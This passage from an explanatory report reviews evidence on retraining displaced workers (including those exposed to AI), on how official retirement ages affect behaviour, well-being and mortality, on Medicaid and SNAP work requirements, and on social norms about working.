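Retraining can keep people in work when they lack skills that employers want. Across many countries, people who finish a training programme are on average six or seven percentage points more likely to have a job a year or more later. But results vary widely. In one of the largest American experiments, offering people training did not measurably raise their earnings.

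Retraining tries to make a person more valuable to employers who are already hiring, whereas a public job scheme creates a job for them. Retraining therefore affects the pay people can get, not their motivation to work. Suppose a former machine operator's reservation wage, the lowest pay they will accept, is $15 an hour. Employers now pay only $12 for the operator's skills, so the operator stays at home. A course that raises the offer to $18 brings the operator back to work, even though their reservation wage, and therefore their wish to work, has not changed.

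Enrolment is a poor measure of motivation too. Many European governments require unemployed people to attend programmes to keep their benefits. Voluntary programmes, which are more common in the United States, probably attract people who are already keen to work.

### What 207 evaluations found

*What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) pooled 857 estimates from 207 studies of programmes for job seekers. The table shows how many percentage points each main type of programme changed the share of participants with a job, on average.

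| Programme | Within a year of finishing | One to two years after | More than two years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | +2.0 | +6.6 | +6.7 |
| Help with job search | +1.2 | +2.0 | +1.1 |
| Subsidised private jobs | +1.1 | +6.2 | +21.1 |
| Public jobs | −3.6 | −1.1 | +0.8 |

The benefits of training appear slowly because people often stop looking for jobs while they are on a course, an effect economists call lock-in. Help with job search avoids this delay but teaches few lasting skills. The 21-point figure for private jobs comes from only 16 estimates, and the effect did not grow in the few programmes with results for several periods.

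Public jobs do worst because the table counts only what happens after the programme ends. Their poor result suggests that a public job seldom leads to an ordinary one, but it is compatible with the gains in well-being that people in the German and French schemes had while employed.

The long-run figure for training is less certain than it looks, because only 13 per cent of the training estimates come from randomised trials. Across all types of programme, the effect in randomised trials shrank over time from 4.4 points to 0.5, while in other studies it grew from 0.9 to 11.0. Many of the trials tested help with job search, and after adjusting for such differences, Card and colleagues found little gap between the two kinds of study. Even so, most of the evidence for lasting gains from training comes from non-randomised studies, in which the trainees may have been more determined to find work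 from the start.

### When the offer of training is random

The US government tested its main programme in the Workforce Investment Act Gold Standard evaluation, which randomly assigned about 35,000 people who came to job centres in 28 areas to one of three packages: basic information, information plus one-to-one help from staff, or both plus access to money for training. Fortson and colleagues (2017) followed them for 30 months. One-to-one help raised earnings, but access to training money added no measurable gain. Many people without that money found training elsewhere, which weakened the test, and 30 months is a short time for a long course to raise earnings.

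Courses designed around one industry have done much better. Katz, Roth, Hendra and Schaberg (2022), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed randomised trials of programmes that prepare low-wage workers for fields such as health care and information technology. Earnings rose by roughly 12 to 34 per cent, partly because more participants found work and partly because they moved into better-paid occupations. But these programmes screen applicants for basic skills and motivation, so a government that sent every displaced worker on such a course should expect smaller gains.

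### Two verdicts on Trade Adjustment Assistance

From 1962 the United States ran Trade Adjustment Assistance, which paid for retraining for people who had lost their jobs to foreign competition and extended their unemployment benefits while they studied. The programme often failed to reach them. According to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026), officials approved none of the first 26 applications in more than six years, and Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

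For people who did get help, the two main studies disagree. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants in 26 states with similar people who had claimed unemployment benefits in the same areas. Participants averaged 49 weeks in education or training, against 6 in the comparison group, and 51 per cent gained a qualification, against 21 per cent. Yet in the fourth year after losing their jobs, they earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group and worked 33 weeks, against 35. Only 37 per cent of those who had trained for an occupation were working in it. Younger participants had caught up with their comparison group by the end, but older ones had not.

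*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) found the opposite using records on about 300,000 workers. The Labor Department sent each application to an investigator, and some investigators were more lenient than others, so similar groups of laid-off workers could get different decisions depending on who handled their case. This comes close to random assignment. Workers whose applications succeeded gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but earned a total of about $50,000 more over ten years. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more.

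Timing explains part of the disagreement. The people Schochet and colleagues studied lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, so many finished their courses in the middle of a deep recession, while most of the comparison group had gone back to work before it began. A four-year study also captures all the earnings lost during training but only the beginning of any gain. The results also depend on the comparison group. When Schochet and colleagues compared participants only with people who had used up their unemployment benefits, the programme seemed to raise employment and leave earnings unchanged. Hyman's study accounts better for hidden differences between the groups and is the stronger evidence on the long run.

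However, the yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year. Hyman thinks this was most likely because the new skills went out of date, since most courses were short and vocational. Automation could make new skills obsolete before the gains cover the cost of training. Suppose a course costs the government $20,000, costs the worker $10,000 in lost pay, and then raises the worker's pay by $6,000 a year. It takes five years to recover the $30,000. If a machine takes over the new job after three years, the worker is $8,000 better off, but society has lost $12,000.

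### People leaving jobs exposed to AI

In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) examined 1.9 million spells of training under the current federal programme between 2012 and 2024. They compared trainees with similar people who had received only help with their job search. For people whose old jobs consisted largely of tasks that AI could do, training raised earnings by about $900 a quarter before 2020 and by $2,900 a quarter in 2022–2024.

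Most of that gain came from moving into work that is less exposed to AI. An earlier version of the study found that people from exposed jobs gained about $1,470 a quarter, but those who trained for AI-intensive work gained 29 per cent less. How long the benefit of moving to less exposed work lasts will depend on how quickly AI reaches those occupations.

These gains are surprisingly large compared with the Gold Standard result, and there are reasons to discount them. Caseworkers decide who gets training, and they may choose people who would have done well anyway. Hyman and colleagues followed earnings for only three quarters after training. Their main sample also includes only people who had found work again, so they could not tell whether training kept anyone from dropping out of the workforce. The gains were largest when employers were short of staff, and in late 2026 they no longer were.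 But Card and colleagues found that programmes work better in recessions, so the effect of a weak job market is unsettled.

The sample also doesn't represent everyone whose job AI might take. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the most common exposed occupations in the sample were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk. Better-paid workers may find it easier to change jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* counts 37.1 million Americans in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, and estimates that 26.5 million of them are in occupations whose workers are relatively well placed to change jobs. Another 6.1 million are in occupations whose workers are poorly placed to do so.

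Jacobs and Canedy (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, using records from the same federal programme. Only about 5 per cent of 23 million completed spells in the programme included formal training. Among people with adequate records, 45 per cent went back to their old industry and 27 per cent to their old occupation. About three quarters of trainees earned more afterwards, but only 39 per cent moved to work with fewer routine mental tasks and 29 per cent to work with fewer routine manual ones.

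Jacobs and Canedy suspect that much of the rise in pay was recovery, since people tend to enter training just after their earnings have fallen. Hyman and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing people who had similar earnings beforehand, so their estimate is better evidence on pay. Jacobs and Canedy provide more information about the jobs people end up in. The most common job after training was driving heavy trucks, which 16 per cent of trainees went on to do. In 2018 Hyman had already used truck drivers as an example of workers who would soon have to compete with self-driving vehicles.

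### Well-being during training

None of these evaluations measured whether participants felt their lives had purpose or worth. Most relied on official records of jobs and pay. Schochet and colleagues did survey participants, but asked about their health.

In Marienthal, people still on the job guarantee's training course rated their status higher than unemployed people elsewhere rated theirs. The course may have provided some of the benefits of a job, or participants may have been looking forward to the job itself.

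The evidence is better for help with job search. JOBS II, a trial in Michigan, randomly offered about 1,800 people who had recently lost their jobs either a booklet or a week of half-day workshops on how to look for work and cope with rejection. Vinokur and colleagues (2000) found that two years later, people offered the workshops were more likely to have a job and had fewer symptoms of depression. Some of the improvement in mood presumably came from having a job.

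### One person's gain can be another's loss

Nearly all these studies compare people who got help with people who did not, which can exaggerate the benefit to society. Suppose ten people compete for five jobs, and five of them receive coaching. Employers hire four of the coached applicants and one of the others. An evaluator would conclude that coaching raised employment from 20 to 80 per cent, but five people would have been hired even if nobody had been coached.

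Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, tested whether helping some job seekers hurts others in 235 local labour markets in France. They randomly varied the share of young, educated job seekers who were offered intensive help, from none in some areas to all in others. After eight months, people offered help were more likely to have a stable job than people in the same areas who were not offered it. But part of this gap arose because the people left out did worse than similar people in areas with no programme. These losses were greatest where jobs were scarce. The participants' gains soon faded, and the programme had very little net benefit.

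Training should cause less displacement than coaching if it lets people fill vacancies that would otherwise stay empty. It can still create a queue of its own, because teachers and places on courses are limited. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models the number of people who finish retraining each year as

completions = *Z* × (1 − e^(−*ρU*/*Z*))

where *Z* is the most people the system can handle in a year, *U* is the number of people waiting or in training, and *ρ* is the rate at which each would finish if there were no queue. Take a system that can handle 100,000 people a year, with *ρ* equal to one. If 50,000 people need retraining, they finish at a rate of about 39,000 a year, or nearly eight for every ten people. If 300,000 need it, they finish at a rate of about 95,000 a year, or roughly three for every ten.

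In Levy Yeyati's model, people facing a long wait for retraining are more likely to give up and live on disability benefits or a pension. Levy Yeyati compares two economies that automate the same amount of work. When most of the change takes 14.6 years, 8 per cent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good, compared with 26 per cent when it takes 4.4 years. The 8 per cent is set to match data on displaced workers, while the 26 per cent is a prediction that depends on the model's assumptions. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it means that people can drop out of work even if they never stopped wanting to work. Opening more course places early would help.

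### If no human skill commands a wage

Levy Yeyati assumes that part of the economy is not automated and can absorb people who retrain, although wages there fall if too many arrive at once. Jacobs and Canedy point out that there may not be enough secure, well-paid work to retrain into, and that it is unclear how any training programme could solve that. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) treats retraining as a way to raise the share of lost income that displaced workers recover. In past waves of displacement, workers have recovered less than they lost, and under mass automation they could recover almost none of it.

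The financial return on a course is roughly the extra pay it brings each year, multiplied by the number of years before the skill goes out of date, minus the cost. Better teaching can raise the extra pay only if some employer would pay more for the skill. If machines did everything more cheaply, trained and untrained workers would both earn almost nothing from their labour, and the return would be negative however good the course was. Retraining could still bring a positive return in jobs that customers prefer a person to do, but only for as many people as those jobs could employ.

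Only education for its own sake would remain. A class has fixed hours, classmates and goals set by someone else, so it could provide several of the benefits that Jahoda thought people rarely arrange for themselves. But extra free time did little to make the Marienthal villagers or the recipients in the OpenResearch trial study more. Neither group had a teacher expecting them at a set time, which might have made a difference.

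A government could pay people to attend retraining, much as Trade Adjustment Assistance supported workers through a year or more of classes, and that would probably fill the classes. Attendance without payment is harder to predict, because nearly everyone in the retraining studies was hoping for a job at the end.

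## What does retirement show about life without paid work?

Retirement is the one mass exit from work that governments design, pay for and treat as honourable. Unlike the people in the retraining studies, most retirees are not hoping for another job. Their experience suggests that a government can change when people stop working simply by naming an official retirement age, and that stopping does not have to reduce people's sense of purpose. Sense of purpose rose among Americans who retired because they had become eligible for a pension. The evidence on memory and survival is less reassuring. Nearly everyone in these studies had also worked for decades before retiring.

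### How an official age changes when people stop

*Reference Points for Retirement Behavior* (Seibold 2021) used pension records on 8.6 million Germans who retired between 1992 and 2014. Germany has three official retirement ages: the early retirement age, when people can first claim a pension; the full retirement age, from which they can claim it without a deduction; and the normal retirement age, after which it grows for each month they wait. Of the workers who left their jobs at 55 or later, 29 per cent left in the month they reached one of these ages.

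Money could explain this, because the financial reward for working also changes at these ages. For someone who can already claim a pension,

reward for working another month = pay after tax + increase in later pension payments − pension given up that month

Before the full retirement age, each month of delaying retirement raises the pension by 0.3 per cent. At that age the increase stops, so the reward for working drops abruptly. To separate the effect of money from that of the official age, Seibold also looked at 258 thresholds where the reward changes but no official age applies. For example, workers qualify for a better pension once they have paid contributions for 15 or 35 years. If people responded only to money, similar changes in the reward would lead similar numbers of people to retire.

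For each threshold, Seibold drew a smooth curve through the number of people who left work on either side of it and counted how many more left at the threshold than the curve predicted. In the table, an excess of 10 means that for every 100 people who would have left then anyway, another 1,000 left.

| Threshold | Change in the reward for working on | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Full retirement age of 63, workers with a recognised disability | −33% | 10.4 |
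| Age 63 with no official label, workers on the disability pension | −29% | 0.04 |
| Early retirement age of 60, women born in 1945–46 | −7% | 12.2 |
| 15 years of contributions, women born in 1945–46 | −28% | 1.4 |
| Normal retirement age, average of all groups | +50% | 32.7 |

The two groups at age 63 are not quite alike, since people on the disability pension are too ill to work more than three hours a day and may have little choice about when to stop. The comparison among women avoids this problem, and they too responded far more to the official age than to a larger sum of money. The last row shows that the excess is largest at the normal retirement age, even though the reward for working goes up there. Across all the thresholds, Seibold estimates that people respond about seven times as strongly to an official age as to money alone.

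Employers explain little of this. German firms can require people to leave at the normal retirement age, but 28 per cent of self-employed people in the pension system also stopped working in the exact month they reached an official retirement age. Some people may stop at the early retirement age because they lack the savings to stop before they can claim a pension, so Seibold bases the main conclusions on the full and normal ages.

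When the government raised an official retirement age, people retired later. For women born between 1940 and 1944, Germany raised the full retirement age from 60 to 65, by one month for each month of birth. The peak in women leaving work moved with it, even to odd ages such as 62 years and four months. On average, women stopped work about four months later for each year that the official age rose. Seibold calculates that raising the normal retirement age from 65 to 66 would delay retirement by three months on average and gain the government €1.1 billion a year. To achieve the same delay with financial incentives, the government would have to almost double the reward for late retirement, at a net cost of €1 billion. Reck and Seibold find that a higher normal retirement age would benefit German society overall, while the benefit of larger financial rewards is unclear.

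### Claiming a pension and leaving work in the United States

The American evidence is clearer about pensions than about work. For people born between 1938 and 1943, the United States raised the full retirement age from 65 to 66 in two-month steps. This cut the pension at every claiming age, but around the full retirement age it hardly changed the gain from waiting another month to claim. Someone with a new full retirement age of 65 years and four months therefore had no particular financial reason to claim in that month.

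In *Framing Social Security Reform*, Behaghel and Blau (2012) found that pension claims moved to the new full retirement ages anyway. Under the old rules, about 30 per cent of the people who had not claimed a pension before 65 claimed one at 65. They attribute 14 of those 30 percentage points to 65 being the full retirement age. The effect on work was much smaller. Of the people still working at 65, 4.6 per cent left each month, and the official age accounts for only 0.9 percentage points of that. After the reform, fewer people left work at 65, but no consistent new peaks appeared at the later ages.

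The two countries may differ because Americans often claim a pension and keep working, while only 2.5 per cent of the Germans in Seibold's records had any earnings alongside their pension. An official retirement age can lead people to claim a pension without changing how much they work.

### Whether an official age is a norm

An official retirement age might influence people because they take it as advice from the government, or because they feel that others expect them to stop working then. Seibold favours a third explanation, as do Behaghel and Blau. In this explanation, people use the official age as a reference point when they plan, and departing from it feels like a loss, either of pension or of free time.

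The main evidence against the advice explanation is that the people who should need advice least respond as strongly as others, or more so. Better-educated Germans followed the official ages as much as anyone, and Americans with higher scores on memory and number tests responded more to the reform than those with low scores. Behaghel and Blau also doubt that a social norm is responsible, because the first people affected by the reform changed their behaviour at once, and norms usually change slowly. But a norm of retiring "at the official age" could stay the same while the age itself moved, which weakens their argument.

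Over a longer period, the US government seems to have created a custom of retiring at 65. Research that Behaghel and Blau cite found little sign of Americans retiring at that age between 1900 and 1920, but a clear peak by 1940, five years after the country set up its public pension with 65 as the pension age. Telling people more often about the official age has had less effect. In 2002, Germany's pension fund began sending workers a letter every year, instead of one letter at 55, and the first paragraph gave the date they would reach their normal retirement age. The share retiring at that age rose by only two or three percentage points.

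These findings concern people who would have retired within a few years anyway, and the official retirement age shifted the date by months. They are good evidence that a government can influence when people retire if they already expect to do so soon, but much weaker evidence that it could persuade 30-year-olds to stop working, or to keep working, by announcing that this was normal.

### From unemployed to retired

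People who are unemployed when they retire provide a better test of the norm itself. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) followed 696 Germans who had been unemployed for at least two years when they retired, and about 2,100 who retired from a job. Each year they rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The average stayed at 7.2 for those who left a job but rose from 6.1 to 6.5 for the unemployed. Retirement gave the unemployed no more free time, and their household income rose by only about 6 per cent. A 2014 version of the study also reports a substantial increase in their life satisfaction.

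Hetschko and colleagues attribute the rise to social expectations. Society expects able-bodied people of working age to have a job, so unemployed people fall short every day, but it doesn't expect this of retired people. An unemployed person who retires therefore stops falling short, even though they spend their days the same way. This fits Paul and colleagues' finding that retired people have nearly as much status as people with jobs.

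Unemployed men who retired gained 0.41 points more in life satisfaction than similar men who retired from a job. Women whose last spell of unemployment was their first hardly gained at all, though women with earlier spells did. Hetschko and colleagues think this supports their explanation, presumably because people expect men more than women to have a job. For comparison, getting married raises life satisfaction by about 0.2 points, according to *How retiring makes unemployed happier*, the same researchers' summary on VoxEU.

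Retirement also replaces an uncertain benefit with a secure pension and ends the duty to look for work. People who had been job-hunting just before retiring gained about 0.4 points more than others, though the estimate is imprecise. Relief from searching probably explains some of the rise, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because people who had not been searching gained too, and for most of the period unemployed Germans aged 58 or over could draw benefits without having to accept job offers.

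This is some of the strongest evidence that a government can change how it feels to be without work, because retiring changed little except the person's official position. But Hetschko and colleagues counted only retirees who said they did not intend to work again. According to VoxEU, a government can make retirement compulsory but cannot force anyone to accept it. If a government relabelled all jobless adults as retired, those who still wanted a job might gain nothing.

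### Purpose after leaving a job

Retired people report less purpose than people who work. Best and Hill (2020), in *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?*, surveyed 558 people in Hawaii and found that the fully retired scored lower on sense of purpose than workers and the partly retired, who did not differ from each other. But illness or a partner's death can reduce someone's sense of purpose and also lead them to retire, so a simple comparison makes retirement look worse than it is.

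Yemiscigil, Powdthavee and Whillans (2021), in *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, tried to remove this problem with data on 8,113 Americans. Every four years, the survey asked people how much they agreed with seven statements, such as "I have a sense of direction and purpose in life". At first the researchers found the usual pattern, in which retired people scored 0.21 standard deviations below workers of the same age.

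They then used the ages at which Americans qualify for a public pension (62 for a reduced pension, 65 to 67 for a full one). People reach these ages regardless of their health or mood, so a change in purpose just afterward probably comes from the retirements that pension eligibility triggers. Reaching 62 raised the share of people who were retired by about 17 percentage points. If, for example, average purpose across the whole group rose by 0.05 standard deviations at that age, and the rise came entirely from those 17 people in every 100, their purpose would have risen by about 0.3 standard deviations on average.

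On this basis, Yemiscigil and colleagues estimate that retirement raised purpose by 0.32 standard deviations, a slightly larger effect than three years of payments had in the German cash trial. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.57. The gain was 0.37 in the first four years and 0.20 in the next four, though the later figure could be due to chance. Money may have contributed, because pensions become available at the same birthdays, but adjusting for household income, health and marriage reduced the estimate only to 0.29.

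The researchers conclude that the gains came from people of lower social standing who left jobs they disliked. Their evidence is indirect. The people who retired because they had turned 62 were 44 per cent less likely than the whole sample to be highly satisfied with their jobs, and 36 per cent less likely to have a degree. But the researchers did not show that people with these characteristics gained more than others who retired. The result therefore provides little evidence about professionals who love their work and stay in it until 70. It does suggest that work was making it harder for many people in unrewarding jobs to have a sense of purpose.

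What people do in retirement also seems to matter. In *Does being active mean being purposeful in older adulthood?*, Lewis and Hill found that older Americans reported more purpose at times when they did more leisure activities. Settels and Böckerman (2025) found that people who became more involved with their friends and family as they retired had a better transition. Both results are correlations, and people who already feel well may find it easier to go out.

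### Memory and mortality

The best-known warning about retirement comes from Rohwedder and Willis (2010), who compared the memory of people in their early sixties across the United States, England and eleven other European countries. In countries where pension rules encouraged earlier retirement, people of this age remembered fewer words from a list read aloud to them. Rohwedder and Willis concluded that early retirement damages memory, possibly because people face fewer mental demands at home or stop investing in their skills as retirement approaches.

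Later researchers have disputed the size of the effect. Bingley and Martinello (2013) pointed out that pension ages and schooling vary together across countries and between men and women, and that schooling improves memory in old age. Allowing for this removes much of the apparent damage. Coe and colleagues (2012) studied Americans whose employers had offered them early retirement for a limited time, and found no clear effect on office workers and, if anything, better results for manual workers. But Bonsang, Adam and Perelman (2012) followed older Americans over several years, using the same pension ages as Yemiscigil and colleagues, and did find a decline. Retirement may therefore weaken some people's memory, but probably much less than the first comparison suggested.

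The evidence on deaths is harder to dismiss. Fitzpatrick and Moore (2016), in *The Mortality Effects of Retirement*, used death certificates for the whole United States from 1979 to 2012. They found that male deaths rose by 2 per cent just after men turned 62, whereas ageing alone should raise deaths gradually. About a tenth of men retire in the month they turn 62. If the extra deaths all occurred among those men, stopping work raised their risk of dying by about 20 per cent. Fitzpatrick and Moore calculate that if the higher risk lasted until 66, it would shorten these men's lives by about three months on average.

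Further findings make retirement a likely cause of the rise in deaths. The rise was largest among groups that left work in the greatest numbers at 62, such as unmarried men and men who had not finished high school, and it did not follow changes in income or health insurance. According to a summary from Purdue University, where Moore later worked, deaths did not jump at 62 before the 1960s, when 62 was not yet a pension age. For women the rise was about 1 per cent, no larger than at nearby ages.

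In European studies that Fitzpatrick and Moore review, early retirement reduced deaths among Dutch public-sector workers and Swedish army officers, made no difference in Norway and raised deaths among male manual workers in Austria. The circumstances of leaving work may explain some of the difference. The Austrian men left through extended unemployment benefits, while the Swedish officers were offered early retirement.

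The American studies of purpose and mortality rely on the same birthday and on similar people, many of them with little education and low pay. On average, people felt more purpose after they stopped working, but men were also more likely to die. Both findings can be true because even a job that someone dislikes can provide routine and company, and losing these may harm some men's health. A government that judged mass retirement by surveys of well-being could miss this harm, because people who die are no longer surveyed.

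### Organised unpaid work in Baltimore

If some retirees need routine and company, organised volunteering might provide both. The Experience Corps trial in Baltimore tested this with 702 people aged 60 or over, mostly Black women. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to help in primary schools for 15 hours a week over two school years. The volunteers worked in teams, helped children with reading and behaviour, and received a small allowance for expenses. The researchers told the control group about ordinary volunteering opportunities in the city.

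Gruenewald and colleagues (2016) measured how much participants wanted to help the next generation and how much they felt they had. After 4, 12 and 24 months, people assigned to the schools scored higher than the control group on both. The gains were larger for those who took part more. Both measures are close to a sense of purpose, though they don't cover all of it.

The job experiments in Bangladesh and Austria did not measure whether having a job made people want to work more. In Baltimore, however, doing useful unpaid work strengthened the wish to be useful, which is one of the few randomised findings that an activity can increase a form of work motivation as well as satisfy it.

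Experience Corps may also have protected participants' brains. Carlson and colleagues (2015) scanned 111 of the participants and found that, over two years, brain regions important for memory shrank in men in the control group but not in men who volunteered. Only a few dozen men had scans, and the effect in women was weaker, so the finding needs testing in a larger trial.

All the participants had applied to volunteer and had passed checks on their reading and memory, so the trial cannot show how people with no interest in helping would respond. It does show that people can keep regular hours without a wage. The schools gave the volunteers a timetable, colleagues and children who expected them to turn up. Jahoda thought people rarely arrange such things for themselves.

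### What a 25-year-old without a job would lack

Suppose that after mass automation a 25-year-old has a secure basic income and has never had a job. Like a retired person, they would receive regular money without being expected to work, and many other people would be in the same position. But they would have no past career and no pension they had earned.

People's careers seem to affect their well-being even after they retire. Hetschko and colleagues at first found no sign that unemployment just before retirement did lasting harm. Their later study, *Looking back in anger?* (2019), found that it did reduce life satisfaction in retirement for people who had lost their jobs against their will, but not for those who had chosen or influenced the decision. *I Can't Forget about U* (Clark and Lepinteur, 2024) used data on retirees across Europe and found that unemployment at any point in working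 life still affected their well-being. The effect was larger for people who had probably expected more from their careers.

How these findings apply to someone who never worked depends on why being out of work harms people. If the harm comes from rejection and disappointed hopes, a 25-year-old who grew up without expecting a job might escape it. If people need achievements to look back on, that person would be worse off than any retiree in these studies. Chosen and unwanted unemployment leave the same gap in a career but affect people differently, which suggests that the harm comes from rejection. But these gaps were usually short compared with a working life.

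A similar limit applies to the idea that people must earn their retirement. VoxEU reports no sign of a norm that people should work right up until they retire. But Germans who retired early because of unemployment still needed at least 15 years in the pension system, so the study cannot show how people feel about an income they never contributed to. A government could give a basic income some of the security of a pension by making it a legal right from birth, though it might not bring the same respect, or have as many voters defending it because they believe they have paid for it.

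Life without paid work should be easier when peers are in the same position. Hetschko and colleagues cite research from Britain, Germany, Australia and South Africa in which the gap in well-being between people with and without jobs was smaller where local unemployment was higher. This supports the guess by Jahoda and colleagues that unemployment might be easier to bear where everyone shares it. But the gap may be smaller partly because people with jobs worry more about losing them when many of their neighbours are out of work. Still, a 25-year-old in an automated economy would have far more company on a weekday than someone who retires at 60 today.

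The gain in purpose is the result least likely to apply to people who have never had a job. Americans who retired at 62 were often leaving jobs they disliked, so some of what they felt was probably relief, which someone who had never worked would not feel. Retirees also bring friends, skills and often a family from their working years, while a 25-year-old would have to build these without the help of a workplace. The rise in purpose was clear only for the first four years, so it is weak evidence of how someone would feel after forty years without work.

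## Can rules, norms and shorter hours change how much people want to work?

Official retirement ages mostly affect people who were about to stop working anyway. To influence people in mid-career, a government can threaten to withdraw benefits, try to change what people think others expect of them, or shorten working hours. In recent American studies, threatening to withdraw benefits caused many people to lose them but got few, if any, of those people into work. Local expectations about work seem to matter more, and an experiment in Saudi Arabia changed behaviour within months by correcting people's beliefs about their peers. Short working weeks appear to preserve most of a job's mental health benefits, but nobody has shown that they make people want to work more.

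### Work requirements

A work requirement gives people a benefit only if they do a set amount of work and prove it. The incentive is the opposite of the one in Marienthal, where the relief rule penalised paid work. Under the main American rules, people lose the benefit if they work less than 80 hours a month.

In June 2018 Arkansas became the first US state to apply a work requirement to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Adults aged 30 to 49 who were not exempt had to work, train, look for a job or volunteer for 80 hours a month, and report it online. Those who failed to do so for three months within a year lost their insurance. *Medicaid Work Requirements* (Sommers, Goldman and colleagues, 2019) used telephone surveys of about 6,000 people to compare this age group with other ages in Arkansas and with people in three other southern states.

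The food assistance programme SNAP has had work requirements for much longer. Virginia suspended its rule for childless adults after the 2008 financial crisis and brought it back in October 2013. The rule stopped applying at 50, so *Employed in a SNAP?* (Gray, Leive and colleagues, 2023) compares people just under 50 with people just over it. *The Disenrollment and Labor Supply Effects of SNAP Work Requirements* (Cook and East, 2024) studies parents in another state, who could be required to join a job-search programme once their youngest child turned six.

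| Rule | People covered | Effect on benefits | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid, Arkansas, 2018 | Adults aged 30 to 49 | Coverage down 13 points, share uninsured up 7 points | No significant change |
| SNAP, Virginia, from 2013 | Childless adults under 50 | Participation down 53% after 18 months | Close to zero |
| SNAP job-search programme, one western state, 2012–2020 | Parents whose youngest child had turned six | Parents' own receipt down 57% over six months | No significant change |

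In Virginia, only 40 of every 100 existing recipients subject to the rule were still getting food assistance after 18 months, compared with about 63 who would have been without it. Gray and colleagues can rule out an average rise in employment of more than 3.5 percentage points. Even if employment rose by that much, the rule would have removed six or seven people from the programme for each extra person in work. Homeless people and people with no previous earnings were especially likely to drop out. Some, but not all, versions of the analysis showed signs of higher earnings among people close to the threshold for keeping the benefit.

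The Arkansas rule could move few people into work because nearly 97 per cent of the target group already met the requirement or should have been exempt before it began. Many lost their insurance anyway because they did not know about the rule or could not follow it. A third of those with coverage had heard nothing about it. Only half of the people the state had told to report their activities did so regularly. The most common reason people gave for not reporting was that they thought they did not meet the requirement, but all 22 who gave this reason in fact qualified.

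Only 14 per cent of the people Sommers and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and a survey of this size could miss a small rise in employment. But a follow-up, *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas* (2020), still found no gain in employment after 18 months. By then a judge had halted the work requirement and most people had their insurance back. Among those who had lost it in the previous year, 64 per cent had put off taking medicines because of the cost.

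The study of parents gives the best evidence on why people lose benefits. The programme required 48 contacts with employers over three months and some online training, but not a job, so people could not lose benefits simply for failing to find work. Cook and East conclude that the administrative burden was the main cause. Parents with the highest previous earnings kept their benefits by getting exemptions, while those with the lowest earnings lost the most.

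Some evidence is more favourable. *Work Effort and Work Requirements for Food Assistance among U.S. Adults* studied only people with low incomes and little education, and found that they worked less after passing 50, but only in places and years where the SNAP work requirement was in force. This suggests that the requirement had been keeping some of them in work. Survey-based studies have produced mixed results, however, partly because many people do not report receiving SNAP. *The Effect of Food Assistance Work Requirements on Labor Market Outcomes* used administrative records from nine states and found no significant change in employment at the same age limit.

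Work requirements in cash welfare have a better record. Cook and East note that the welfare-to-work programmes of the 1980s and 1990s mostly raised employment slightly, but household income fell because families lost benefits. AEI, the think tank where Corinth and Mayhew work, cites an analysis in which average income rose once earnings and tax credits were included, but questions whether the result applies to SNAP and Medicaid. People on cash welfare may have had more room to increase their work than the Arkansans, nearly all of whom already met the requirement.

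These studies suggest that recent work requirements barely changed participation. None of them measured whether people wanted to work more, so the effect on motivation is unknown.

### The American rules now

In 2025 Congress extended work requirements to Medicaid across most of the country. From 1 January 2027, most adults aged 19 to 64 who get Medicaid through state expansions of the programme must either do 80 hours a month of work, community service or training, study at least half-time, or earn $580 a month. CMS's *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026), from the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, exempts parents of children under 14 and people who are medically frail, among others.

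On 13 November 2026 CMS gave states the option, until the end of June 2027, of checking whether people comply with Medicaid work requirements without removing anyone for not complying. States have until 11 December to decide. About a dozen have said they will use the extra time, while Iowa, which was due to start on 1 December, has declined it, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the changes.

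Nebraska started early, in May 2026, and its first results resemble those from Arkansas. By the autumn, at least 1,090 people had lost coverage or failed to get it. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) found that 92 per cent of those who lost it at renewal had not supplied the information the state asked for. Some of them may have been out of work, since the figures show only that they did not prove otherwise. About two thirds of Nebraska's non-elderly, non-disabled adults on Medicaid were working or studying before the rule began, according to research cited by ABC News (2026). The Congressional Budget Office expects the national policy to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034, according to Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026).

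The 2025 law also extended the SNAP rule to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is 14 to 17. The number of people receiving SNAP fell from 41.7 million in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026, faster than officially forecast. The law made other changes to SNAP, so the work requirement does not account for the whole fall.

### Local expectations about work

Other people's opinions can put pressure on someone even without an official rule. Stutzer and Lalive (2004) measured this pressure using a Swiss referendum on cutting unemployment benefits. They took the share of each community's voters who supported the cut as a sign of how strongly people there believed it is wrong to live off public money.

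Stutzer and Lalive (2002), in *Soziale Arbeitsnorm und Arbeitslosigkeit in der Schweiz*, found that unemployed people in Swiss communities with a stronger social norm to work got jobs sooner and were more willing to accept a new job. But unemployment also reduced their life satisfaction more. Stutzer and Lalive think social pressure probably explains both results. If so, the norm raised participation and the wish to have a job by making unemployment more painful.

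These are comparisons between places, and voters may be less sympathetic to the unemployed where jobs are easy to find. That could explain why the unemployed there found work faster, but it explains their unhappiness less convincingly, since unemployment should be less worrying when it is likely to be short.

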